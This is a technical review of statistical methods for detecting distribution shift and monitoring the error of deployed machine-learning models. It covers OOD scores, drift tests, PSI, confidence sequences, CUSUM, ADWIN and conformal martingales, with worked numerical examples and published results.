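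| Energy | −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ) | All the logits are low |
| Mahalanobis distance | min over k of (h − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μₖ) | The features are far from every class average |

Here h is the input's feature vector from the network's second-to-last layer, μₖ is the average feature vector for class k, and S is the features' covariance matrix within classes. The formula therefore measures distance relative to the usual spread in each direction.

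Energy can distinguish inputs that have the same softmax score. Logits of 8, 4 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 5, 1 and −1, with a maximum of 98%, so the softmax score is 0.02 for both inputs. The energy is −8.0 for the first input and −5.0 for the second, which makes the second look less familiar.

To set a threshold, the operator computes the score on held-out reference inputs and picks the value that 95% of them fall below. If new familiar inputs are exchangeable with the held-out ones, the detector will flag about 5% of them. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of unfamiliar inputs, because that share depends on which unfamiliar inputs arrive. Researchers estimate it on benchmarks. They often report FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts at this threshold, or the AUC, which here is the chance that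 a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones, and 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar. Among 10,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of the 590 flagged inputs, about 16%, are unfamiliar. For half of the flagged inputs to be unfamiliar at the same detection rate, the detector would have to flag less than 1% of familiar inputs.

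The AUC and FPR@95 don't reflect this problem because they don't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Whether 16% precision is good enough depends on what happens to flagged inputs. A hospital might accept 590 extra reviews to find 95 unusual scans, but an automatic system that refused every flagged scan would turn away 495 patients with ordinary scans.

### When detection cannot be learned

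Developers rarely have examples of the unfamiliar inputs a deployed system will receive. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when an algorithm can learn to detect such inputs without examples. The algorithm chooses a rule from a fixed class using only labelled familiar data. They call detection learnable if, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration, the expected risk of the chosen rule approaches that of the best rule in the class as the training data grow.

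"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that detection is not learnable if every pair of distributions is possible, unless all the rules in the class flag exactly the same inputs. The difficulty is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose blurred scans make up 10% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar, a blurred scan is probably familiar, and the best rule accepts it. If half are unfamiliar, the best rule flags it. No algorithm can choose correctly in both cases, because the training data contain only familiar inputs and are therefore the same in both.

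Even without overlap, detection is unlearnable if three conditions hold: for every input, some rule in the class flags it; there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept; and the class has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly its rules can divide up inputs. For fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

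Fang and colleagues also show when detection can be learned for bounded inputs and a finite number of possible familiar distributions. It can be learned if and only if, for each familiar distribution, a single rule performs close to the best possible both on that distribution and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. They conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

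Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They confirm that detection is not always learnable when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions do not overlap, even with no restriction on the detection rules and no fixed limit on the amount of data. But it becomes learnable if a gap of at least a known size τ separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The algorithm accepts everything within τ of a training example and flags the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it raises fewer false alarms as the examples fill the familiar region. Sufficiently smooth probability densities can also make detection learnable when the distributions do not overlap. They suggest that existing methods may work on benchmarks because the benchmark data have such properties. However, an operator cannot verify that a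 gap of size τ will separate familiar and unfamiliar inputs that have not arrived yet.

### What the scores measure

A cat-and-dog classifier may label an airplane with high confidence if the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that small changes to the scores used to detect unfamiliar inputs cannot fix this. Softmax and energy scores measure uncertainty about which known label fits, and distance scores measure whether the network's features are unusual, but neither quantity is the probability that an input came from a different distribution.

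Their experiments show both kinds of failure. When they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs, Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training had not required features that separate cats from dogs. Familiar photographs that fit several labels caused the opposite problem by making the classifier uncertain. The AUC for distinguishing them from images of new classes was only about 0.6.

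Across 14 image models, scores based on logits accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. At that rate, if 1% of inputs were unfamiliar, fewer than 8% of flagged inputs would be unfamiliar. For a 2019 language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the scores accepted over 95% of the sentence pairs from one unfamiliar dataset, which is no better than flagging 5% of inputs at random.

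Larger models learn more varied features, which helps detection, but the improvement with size is slow. Li and colleagues also tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about chosen examples of unfamiliar inputs. It improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by over 10%.

This criticism matters most to an operator who wants to find new classes. An operator who wants to catch mistakes may also want familiar but ambiguous photographs flagged, because the model is more likely to get them wrong. Confident mistakes on new classes are a problem for both operators.

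### What the benchmarks leave out

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared 40 methods on four image benchmarks and found that none was consistently best. A method that ranked highly on one dataset could rank much lower on another. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares its method with 22 earlier ones on both "near" unfamiliar images, which resemble the known classes, and "far" ones, which do not. It takes the earlier methods' results from their own papers and the OpenOOD leaderboard.

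*AP-OOD* (2026) acknowledges that results on particular benchmarks may not indicate a general ability to detect unfamiliar inputs, since a large share of plausible inputs remains untested. For example, three detectors based on CLIP, a 2021 model trained on images and text, performed poorly on a task from *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million specialised industrial images. CLIP also had trouble classifying the familiar images.

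The way researchers build a benchmark can also invalidate its results. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.326 for one detector on a set of documents, far worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar class had been in the training data. When the researchers retrained the model without that class, the AUC rose to 0.911. They then checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets and concluded that taking the two from different sources, as is usual, does not cause this error.

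Detection scores also don't show whether a model fails on unfamiliar inputs. *OODBench* (2026) measures the accuracy of ten models that process images and text. All ten were much less accurate on its hard unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, and some scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Testing whether a batch has changed

The usual tool for whole batches is a two-sample test. Its null hypothesis is that the reference and new inputs come from the same distribution.

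The simplest approach tests each feature separately. For a numerical feature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is

D = max over v of |F_old(v) − F_new(v)|

where F(v) is the share of cases with a value of at most v. With K features, the Bonferroni correction raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below α however the features depend on one another. With 1,000 cases on each side and α at 5%, D must exceed about 0.061 for one feature and 0.087 for 50. These tests miss changes that affect only the relationship between features. If height and weight keep their separate distributions but stop being correlated, no per-feature test will detect it.

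Kernel maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features together. A kernel κ gives each pair of inputs a similarity, close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant ones. Then

MMD² = (average κ within old) + (average κ within new) − 2 × (average κ between old and new)

With a suitable kernel, the population value is zero only if the distributions are identical. To get a p-value, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the labels that mark cases as old or new and counts how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one. Computation time grows with the square of the number of cases, and the test loses power when there are many features.

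A classifier test trains a domain classifier, like the one used for importance weighting, on half of the data. It then checks whether the classifier's accuracy on the other half beats chance. In the two-group example, calling every A "old" and every B "new" gives 65% accuracy. With 1,000 held-out cases, half of each kind, an accuracy of 52.6% is enough to be significant at the 5% level.

All these tests assume that cases are exchangeable when nothing has changed. If ten scans come from each patient, or the operator compares a Sunday with an average week, false alarms will exceed the stated rate.

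### Comparisons of detection methods

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is an influential early comparison of methods for detecting changes in input distributions. It tested them on two sets of small images, which were changed by adding noise, rotating images, removing classes and in other ways. The table shows how often some of the methods detected the changes.

| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
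|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Separate tests on the classifier's outputs did best overall, despite the correction for multiple tests. When 10% of the images were altered, this method detected 25% of changes with 100 images and 54% with 1,000.

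Later work has focused on how researchers evaluate detectors. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* criticises earlier studies for using oversimplified artificial data and incompatible measures, and for not disclosing their tuning. It tests 14 detectors on seven real datasets with controlled changes added, and recommends tuning each detector on datasets other than the one used to score it.

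Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a census dataset with 14 features. When people's ages gradually rose by up to 20 years, KS tests detected the strongest shifts on up to 90% of days, while MMD with default settings almost never did. MMD compares all the features together, so it can miss a change in one of them. Singh also says that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed counts are the same with and without it, so this experiment is weak evidence about the correction.

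### The population stability index

Credit-risk analysts often use the population stability index (PSI) instead of a test. They divide a feature into groups, often ten of equal size in the reference data, and compute

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the old share of group i and qᵢ the new one. By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and one above 0.25 means a substantial change. A move from 80/20 to 50/50 gives 0.42.

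These limits do not account for sample size. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites a proof by Yurdakul and Naranjo that, if nothing has changed, PSI / (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. Here n and m are the numbers of old and new cases, and B is the number of groups. With ten groups, 50 new cases and a very large reference set, the PSI would average 0.18 by chance alone and exceed 0.2 about 35% of the time.

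Singh used an alarm limit of 0.2 and drew every batch from the reference distribution, so every alarm was false. The population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100 cases, on an average of 1.6 days with 200, and on no days with 300. An operator with small batches should calculate a limit from the chi-squared distribution or by repeatedly drawing batches of the same size from the reference data.

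### Statistical significance and harm

With large batches, two-sample tests have the opposite problem. Suppose the average of a feature moves by 0.02 standard deviations, and there are 100,000 cases on each side:

z = 0.02 / √(1/100,000 + 1/100,000) ≈ 4.5

The p-value is below 0.00001. With 1,000 cases on each side, the same shift gives a z of 0.45, far from significant. If the model's error rate rises by five percentage points for each standard deviation of the feature, this shift adds 0.1 points to the error at either sample size. The p-value indicates how confident we can be that some change occurred, but it does not measure the effect on the model.

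Measuring the size of the shift, as the PSI does, avoids part of this problem. If the feature is normally distributed, the shift gives a PSI of about 0.0004, and the average would have to move by about 0.3 standard deviations for the PSI to reach 0.1. But the size of a change in the inputs doesn't measure harm either. If the mix of groups A and B moves from 80/20 to 97/3, the PSI is 0.36, but the error rate falls from 14% to 10.6%.

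Rabanser and colleagues found harmless but detectable shifts in real images. In one dataset, the reference photographs showed objects from one range of angles and the new photographs from another. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new photographs. The tests also detected a significant but harmless difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, partly because people had drawn the sixes differently.

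### How well alarms track performance

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. A test that combined image features and model outputs detected the first wave after a delay, while the classifier's average AUC over 14 findings stayed about the same. The change could still have been harmful, because an average over 14 findings can hide a decline in one of them and doesn't measure performance on a disease outside the list.

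The test's sensitivity also varied in ways that had little to do with medical importance. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but did not detect an increase in those aged 65 or over until it reached 30%. With 500 images it did not detect even large increases in the share of men, while with 4,000 it detected a 40% increase. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

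In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether alarms indicate harm. They applied 30 simulated changes, such as blur and noise, to chest X-rays and monitored two classifiers with MMD. Tests on the networks' internal features raised an alarm in 97% of the 60 combinations of change and classifier, compared with 52% for tests on the logits. On unchanged images, both had false-alarm rates of 3% to 7%.

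They then altered the internal features only in directions that the final layer ignores. All 18 outputs stayed the same apart from rounding error. The test on internal features raised an alarm all six times, and the test on logits never did. The internal features had changed, so these were not statistical false alarms, but the change could not have affected any prediction.

Badea and colleagues also used the size of each signal to predict the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. Predictions based on the change in average output probability were off by 0.0068 on average, compared with 0.0148 for a baseline that always predicted the average rise in the training conditions. Signals from the internal features did no better than this baseline. However, MMD on internal features best predicted losses in AUC and F1, for which the average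 output probability did worse than the baseline. Operators therefore need to test a signal against the performance measure they care about.

The two classifiers had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the study's own minimum of 0.75. Two stronger models gave the same result when the researchers changed only features the models ignored, although signals from the models' internal features predicted the Brier score better than the baseline. The simulated changes did not change any patient's diagnosis, so the study does not test concept shift.

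Detectors with better-calibrated false alarm rates can still react to harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that sequential tests of exchangeability, which allow continuous checking, react to any departure from independent draws from one distribution, whether or not it is harmful. *What Changed?* (2026) found that even detectors that track a model's errors raised alarms under pure covariate shift after calibration, and that retraining, the implied response, was the wrong one.

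### What to do after an alarm

Input alarms are most useful for finding broken data feeds. If a sensor sticks at zero or a supplier switches from pounds to kilograms, per-feature checks can identify the faulty field within one batch, and an engineer can confirm the fault without labels. Counts of missing and impossible values will often reveal the fault sooner.

Detectors can also find inputs that the reference data do not cover, like the new group C, for which importance weighting had no old losses to use. The operator can send those cases to a person or collect labels for them. The learnability results suggest that detection works best when the new cases are clearly different from the old ones.

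When labels take weeks or months to arrive, a drift alarm can show when to collect some early. Kore and colleagues recommend using drift detection this way, to trigger a more expensive evaluation. They add that drift detection remains useful when a hospital regularly labels a sample by hand, because the sample may no longer resemble the current patients.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that a domain classifier most confidently identifies as new. This is an efficient way to find out whether the model fails on those inputs, but their error rate does not estimate the current risk because they are not a random sample. To estimate that risk, the operator needs to label random cases from the new batch.

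## Monitoring error continuously without too many false alarms

An operator who regularly labels a random sample of new cases can monitor the error directly instead of relying on changes in the inputs. The main statistical difficulty is that monitoring requires repeated checks, while an ordinary 95% interval is valid for only one check.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrate this with a simulation. They drew up to 1,000 independent observations, each equal to 1 with a probability of 60% and to 0 otherwise, and used the normal approximation to compute a lower confidence bound on the average:

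x̄ₜ − 1.28 × sₜ/√t

Here x̄ₜ and sₜ are the average and standard deviation of the first t observations. At a sample size chosen in advance, this bound should exceed the true average no more than about 10% of the time, and it kept to that rate in the simulation. Podkopaev and Ramdas then recomputed the bound as data came in, and the share of runs in which it had exceeded the true average at least once quickly rose above 10%.

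If an operator tests all the data so far at the 5% level after each equal-sized batch, and the data are normally distributed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19% after ten batches and 37% after 100. With unlimited checks, a false alarm is certain, because the standardised average eventually exceeds any fixed limit. Two-sample tests of the inputs have the same problem if they run every day.

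One remedy is to divide the 10% among the checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried halving the share with each successive check and, separately, making the share for check i proportional to 1/i². With a check every 25 observations, the halving rule leaves the bound 11 to 12 points below the average however much data arrives, because the level gets stricter as fast as the standard error shrinks. Under the 1/i² rule, the bound is about 6 points below the average after 1,000 observations, compared with 2 points for a single check. Both rules lose precision because they don't account for successive checks sharing most of their data.

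### Confidence sequences and betting

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with a stated probability. One way to build it is to imagine a bettor who doubts the claim that a model's risk is at most ε. The bettor starts with $1 and chooses a bet λₜ before each loss ℓₜ is known. After the loss arrives, the bettor's wealth is

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × [1 + λₜ(ℓₜ − ε)], with 0 ≤ λₜ < 1/ε

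If ε is 10% and λ is 1, an error multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.9 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.9. At a true error rate of 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the game is fair. At a lower error rate, the bettor loses on average.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often a bettor can get rich in such a game. If the claim is true, then

P(wealth ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ

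To see why, suppose the bettor plans to stop on reaching $20. No stopping rule can raise the expected wealth above the initial $1, so the chance of reaching $20 can't exceed 1/20. The operator can therefore check after every case and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the true error rate is 20%, the logarithm of the wealth rises by about 0.044 per case, and the bettor reaches $20 after roughly 70 cases.

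This wealth is a measure of evidence that statisticians call an e-process. It is never negative, and if the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the operator stops.

To get a confidence sequence, the operator runs a separate bettor against every possible value of the risk and keeps the values whose bettors' wealth has not yet reached 1/δ. The wealth of the bettor against the true value has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ, so the true value stays in the interval at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

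A confidence interval that allows unlimited checking is wider than an ordinary one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) gives a 95% confidence sequence for the mean of normal observations with a standard deviation of 1. After 1,000 observations, it extends 0.13 on either side of the sample average, about twice as far as an ordinary interval.

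### The test for harmful shift

Podkopaev and Ramdas turn these bounds into a monitor for harmful shift:

1. Choose a tolerance and a maximum probability δ of ever raising a false alarm.
2. Measure the loss on the reference data and compute U, an upper confidence bound on the reference risk that fails with probability at most δ/2.
3. As labels arrive, update Lₜ, a lower confidence bound on the running risk. The probability that Lₜ ever exceeds the running risk must be at most δ/2.
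4. Raise an alarm when Lₜ > U + tolerance.

If the running risk never exceeds the reference risk by more than the tolerance, a false alarm can occur only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. The probability that either bound is wrong is at most δ, however long monitoring lasts. The operator can also define harm as a proportional increase over the reference risk, by replacing U + tolerance with (1 + tolerance) × U, or use a fixed limit such as 80% accuracy.

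The loss must be bounded, since otherwise a very rare but enormous loss could make the risk high without appearing in the data. The operator also needs labels for all cases or for a random sample, though the labels may arrive late or in batches. Prediction-powered monitoring can reduce the number needed by combining a few labels with many predictions.

The cases must be independent but don't have to come from one distribution. A lower bound built from the betting game assumes that every case has the same expected loss, so for changing risks Podkopaev and Ramdas use an empirical-Bernstein bound, which adapts to the observed variance. This bound also works for dependent cases if the target is the average of each case's expected loss given everything that happened before it.

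Uncertainty about the reference risk can make the test miss harmful shifts. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, U was about 2.5 points above the measured risk with 1,000 reference cases. If the measured error is 14% and the tolerance is five points, the same margin means Lₜ would have to exceed 21.5% for the test to raise an alarm. In the earlier example, the move to a 50/50 mix of groups A and B raises the error to 20%, one point over the true limit of 19%, but this test would almost never detect it. The operator would need at least 4,600 reference cases to bring U within one point of the measured risk.

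### Results on altered images

Podkopaev and Ramdas first applied the test to MNIST-C, a collection of handwritten digits with added distortions. They trained a small neural network on clean digits, fed it new images in batches of 50, and tested whether its error had risen by 10%. They ran the test 50 times for each kind of image. Performance did not degrade on clean digits. The three distortions they tried were motion blur, a zigzag line drawn over the digit, and a shift of the digit to one side. Only the shift, which looks the mildest to a person, consistently harmed performance.

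They also tested a network that returns a set of possible labels for each photograph. They tuned it so that the set would miss the true label at most 10% of the time, and treated a five-point rise in the miss rate as harmful. They tested three levels of fog on photographs from the CIFAR-10-C dataset, and only the heaviest was consistently harmful. Fog did less harm when they tuned the network to return larger sets. Whether a shift is harmful therefore depends on how the system uses its predictions as well as on the images.

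### How the running risk hides recent change

Because the test tracks the running risk, it reacts late to change, as in the thirty-week example, and a longer good record makes the delay worse. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate for 9,000 cases, and then the rate jumps to 20%. After n more cases, the running risk is

(900 + 0.2n) / (9,000 + n)

The running risk exceeds the 12% limit only after more than 2,250 further cases. The alarm takes longer because it depends on the lower bound. If that bound is one point below the average, the alarm takes nearly 3,900 cases. If the problem ends after 1,000 cases, the running risk peaks at 11%, below the limit.

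A bettor with fixed bets has a similar difficulty. If ε is 10% and λ is 1, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.03 per case while the error rate is 10%. After 9,000 such cases, the wealth is about e⁻²⁷⁶, and it takes more than 6,000 cases at a 20% error rate to recover.

### Restarting the test

One remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm as soon as any test rejects. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite Gary Lorden's 1971 result that the average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/δ. This guarantee is weaker than the original test's, because the restarted test will usually raise a false alarm eventually, while the original has at most a δ chance of ever raising one.

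The bettor doesn't need to track thousands of separate fortunes to do this. Let mₙ be the multiplier for case n, such as 1.9 or 0.9. Two classical procedures update a single number:

CUSUM: Cₙ = max(Cₙ₋₁, 1) × mₙ

Shiryaev–Roberts: Rₙ = (Rₙ₋₁ + 1) × mₙ

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts both start at zero and raise an alarm at a threshold c. CUSUM tracks the money of the bettor with the best starting date, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the money of bettors who each start with $1 at a different case. For either one, the average time to a false alarm is at least c cases. In the example, CUSUM never falls below 0.9 during the good period, so with c = 1,000 it detects the jump after about 160 cases.

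The time before a false alarm is measured in cases, so it can be short in days. If an operator labels 1,000 cases a day, a threshold of c = 1,000 guarantees an average of only one day before a false alarm. Guaranteeing an average of a year requires a threshold of 365,000.

Raising the threshold costs relatively little delay. If the error rate jumps from p to q and both are known, Lorden showed that the best possible worst-case delay is approximately ln(c)/D when c is large, where

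D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The table gives the number of cases needed to detect two different jumps.

| Average time to a false alarm | Delay, 10% to 20% | Delay, 10% to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 cases | 210 | 4,400 |
| 100,000 cases | 260 | 5,500 |
| 1,000,000 cases | 310 | 6,600 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer increases the detection delay by half, but a jump in error one fifth as large takes 21 times as long to detect. An operator who needs to catch small changes quickly must label more cases per day.

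### Backward confidence sequences and ADWIN

CUSUM needs a limit or an expected old error rate to bet against. Shekhar and Ramdas avoid this by comparing two confidence sequences. One runs forward from the first case. The other runs backward from the latest case, and the operator rebuilds it after each observation. If the distribution has changed, the forward sequence reflects the old risk and the backward sequence the new one. The procedure raises an alarm when they no longer overlap. To detect only increases in risk, the operator checks whether the backward lower bound exceeds the forward upper bound.

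Shekhar and Ramdas prove that if each sequence fails with probability at most α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. Their proof assumes independent cases, drawn from one distribution before the change and another after it. If there are enough earlier cases to estimate the old risk, the expected delay in detecting a change depends on its size but not on when it happens. With a forward sequence alone, the delay grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases before the change. In one simulated run, the mean moved from 0 to 0.4 standard deviations after 800 observations, and the backward method raised an alarm at observation 1,264.

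ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, uses a window that shrinks when old data stop matching recent data. After each new loss, it considers ways of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. It drops the older part if the two averages differ by at least

√( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ and n = n₀ + n₁

The method assumes independent losses between 0 and 1. If the risk has been constant, the chance of dropping data at any single step is at most δ. A common setting, δ = 0.002, guarantees an average of only about 250 cases before a false alarm, although the actual time is usually much longer.

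In the example with 9,000 good cases, the difference between 10% and 20% error exceeds ADWIN's detection threshold after about 930 new cases, ignoring sampling noise. A common version that uses the observed variance needs about 520. But ADWIN has no tolerance margin, so with enough data it reacts to a half-point increase in error, and it also reacts to decreases. The operator can screen out harmless alarms by comparing the average error in the remaining window with the error limit.

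### Testing the current risk

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the betting game to monitor the current risk. The null hypothesis is that the expected loss on each case, given everything before it, is at most ε. Under this hypothesis the game is never favourable to the bettor, so Ville's inequality applies without assuming independence or a particular type of shift.

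However, the guarantee concerns a stricter claim than a limit on the average error. In the earlier example of a camera with a dirty lens, the error rate averages 10% but is 55% just after an error. The claim that the expected loss never exceeds 12% is therefore false, and a bettor who bets against it only after errors would get rich. An alarm would then be correct even though the average had stayed at 10%. An alarm also means that the risk exceeded ε at some point, but the risk may have fallen since.

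Timans and colleagues set the bet from the average x̄ and variance s² of past losses:

λ = (x̄ − ε) / (s² + (x̄ − ε)²), kept between 0 and 1/(2ε)

The bettor therefore bets nothing while the average is below the limit, which avoids the steady loss of wealth under fixed bets. But if the average covers the whole history, older cases dilute a recent rise in error, as they do with the running risk. With ε at 12%, the bettor in the 9,000-case example would not start betting until about 2,250 cases after the jump. Timans and colleagues also find that detection takes longer when a shift occurs late.

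Using only recent losses shortens the delay in detection but increases the chance of false alarms. The bettor can use any part of the past to choose λ without affecting the false-alarm guarantee, but if old losses are removed from the wealth itself, Ville's inequality no longer covers the whole period.

In one test, they trained a classifier on 11 years of satellite images and monitored it on the next five. For each image, the classifier returned a set of labels, and the monitor tested whether the sets missed the true label more than 10% of the time. The miss rate fell slightly in the second year and then rose sharply. The betting test detected violations sooner than the other methods that guarantee a limit on false alarms. Comparing the running average of the miss rate with the 10% limit was faster but raised alarms too early. They found a similar pattern with simulated outliers in photographs.

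### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale applies the betting game to exchangeability instead of risk. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use it to decide when to retrain a model:

1. Give each labelled case a score, such as the true value minus the model's prediction.
2. Convert the score into a p-value, which is its rank among all scores so far divided by their number, with ties broken at random.
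3. Bet that the p-values are not uniform.
4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold, such as 100.

If the cases are exchangeable, a new score is equally likely to take any rank, so the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. No betting strategy can then profit on average, and the chance that its capital ever reaches 100 times the starting amount is at most 1%.

A bet on small p-values multiplies the money staked by 1.5 − p, while a bet on large ones multiplies it by 0.5 + p. Vovk and colleagues put a third of the money on each bet and keep a third in reserve. After every case they redistribute 1% of the total equally among the three parts, so the bettor can recover if the direction of the change reverses.

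They tested the method on models that predict wine quality. Each run used 1,000 white wines for training, another 1,000 to start the martingale, and then 1,000 red wines. The table shows, over 1,000 runs, the number of red wines processed before the wealth passed 100.

| Score and model | Median delay | Middle half of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Signed error, neural network | 55 | 44 to 72 |
| Signed error, random forest | 70 | 56 to 87 |
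| Signed error, support vector regression | 156 | 100 to 294 |
| Absolute error, random forest | 222 | 131 to 538 |
| Absolute error, support vector regression | 720 | 300 to no alarm |
| Distance to nearest training wine | 29 | 26 to 32 |

The detection delay depended more on the choice of score than on the choice of procedure. CUSUM with a threshold of 10,000 and Shiryaev–Roberts with a threshold of a million had delays similar to those in the table. The fastest score used only the inputs, so it would have raised an alarm just as quickly if the model had predicted red wines perfectly.

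The evidence of a change can also fade. Each score is ranked against all earlier scores, including those since the change, so scores from the new distribution gradually stop looking unusual. In some runs the wealth stopped growing even though the model was still performing badly on red wines.

### Should every change lead to retraining?

Vovk and colleagues argue for retraining when exchangeability fails, because mainstream machine learning assumes independent draws from one distribution, but they don't propose retraining after every change in the inputs. If the score depends on prediction errors and the model still predicts well under a moderate covariate shift, the scores may remain exchangeable and trigger no alarm. In their experiment, the neural network lost the most accuracy on red wines and also produced the fastest-growing wealth.

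Podkopaev and Ramdas object that this connection is unreliable. They simulated label shift with a score designed to fall as performance got worse. The martingales behaved similarly when the share of one class rose slowly from 10% to 45%, which was benign, and when it rose from 50% to 85%, which was harmful. They consistently detected only a sharp increase from 10% to 90%, which reduced accuracy by more than 20 points.

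In a further experiment, the martingales failed to detect a harmful shift that was present from the first case, because without earlier data there was no change to detect. When the shift came after 100 unshifted cases, only a small share of the 50 runs detected it. Vovk and colleagues start with about 1,000 reference cases, which makes detection much easier. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) claim in *WATCH* that methods that track risk directly tend to detect harmful shifts more slowly than conformal martingales.

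If retraining is expensive or risky, the operator has good reason to wait for evidence that the error exceeds a tolerance. A test of exchangeability is more useful when retraining is cheap or when another part of the system relies on exchangeability, as many prediction intervals do. An alarm from this test doesn't by itself show that performance has fallen.

### Adapting the test to benign shifts

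Prinster and colleagues try to keep the speed of conformal martingales while ignoring shifts that reweighting can handle. Their example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A moderate increase in young adult patients is benign because the training data contain many of them and their risk is easy to predict. An influx of patients older than almost anyone in the training data is harmful, and so is a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children.

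In a weighted conformal martingale, the old scores no longer count equally. If s is the new score, the p-value is

p = Σ wᵢ [1(sᵢ > s) + u × 1(sᵢ = s)]

where the sum includes the new score itself, the weights wᵢ add up to 1, 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. In the example where group B grows from 20% to 50% of cases, its old scores would make up half of the comparison instead of a fifth. More large errors from group B would then be expected and would not count as evidence of a change.

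The full method, WATCH, runs two martingales. One uses only the inputs, and its alarm triggers adaptation of the weights in the other. If the weighted martingale then raises an alarm as well, the covariate shift was too extreme for reweighting to correct. If the weighted martingale raises an alarm while the input martingale stays low, WATCH diagnoses concept shift. This diagnosis is useful but not conclusive, because the input martingale may have missed a change in the inputs.

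The false-alarm guarantee requires correct weights, which the operator must estimate. A revision of the paper also added an assumption called bag sufficiency, which earlier versions had omitted by mistake. Prinster and colleagues say this change doesn't affect their experimental results, which include better performance than existing methods on real datasets.

### Models that adapt after deployment

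Test-time adaptation updates a model's parameters during deployment, usually with unlabelled inputs. It can help the model cope with a shift but can also make its performance collapse. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test still works if the operator has labels and scores each case with the version of the model that made the prediction. The running risk is then the average over all versions of the model.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend the test to streams without labels. They flag predictions whose uncertainty, 1 minus the highest class probability, exceeds a threshold. For errors scored as 0 or 1, the idea behind their bound is

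running error ≥ (share of new cases flagged) − (share of reference cases flagged but correct)

If the model flags 30% of new cases, and 6% of reference cases were flagged but correct, its error rate on the new cases is at least 24%. This holds if any increase in the share of cases flagged but correct is no larger than the share of new cases that are wrong but not flagged. The method replaces the two flagged shares with confidence bounds and compares the resulting error bound with the reference risk. After each adaptation, it recalculates the uncertainty threshold by running the updated model on the old labelled data.

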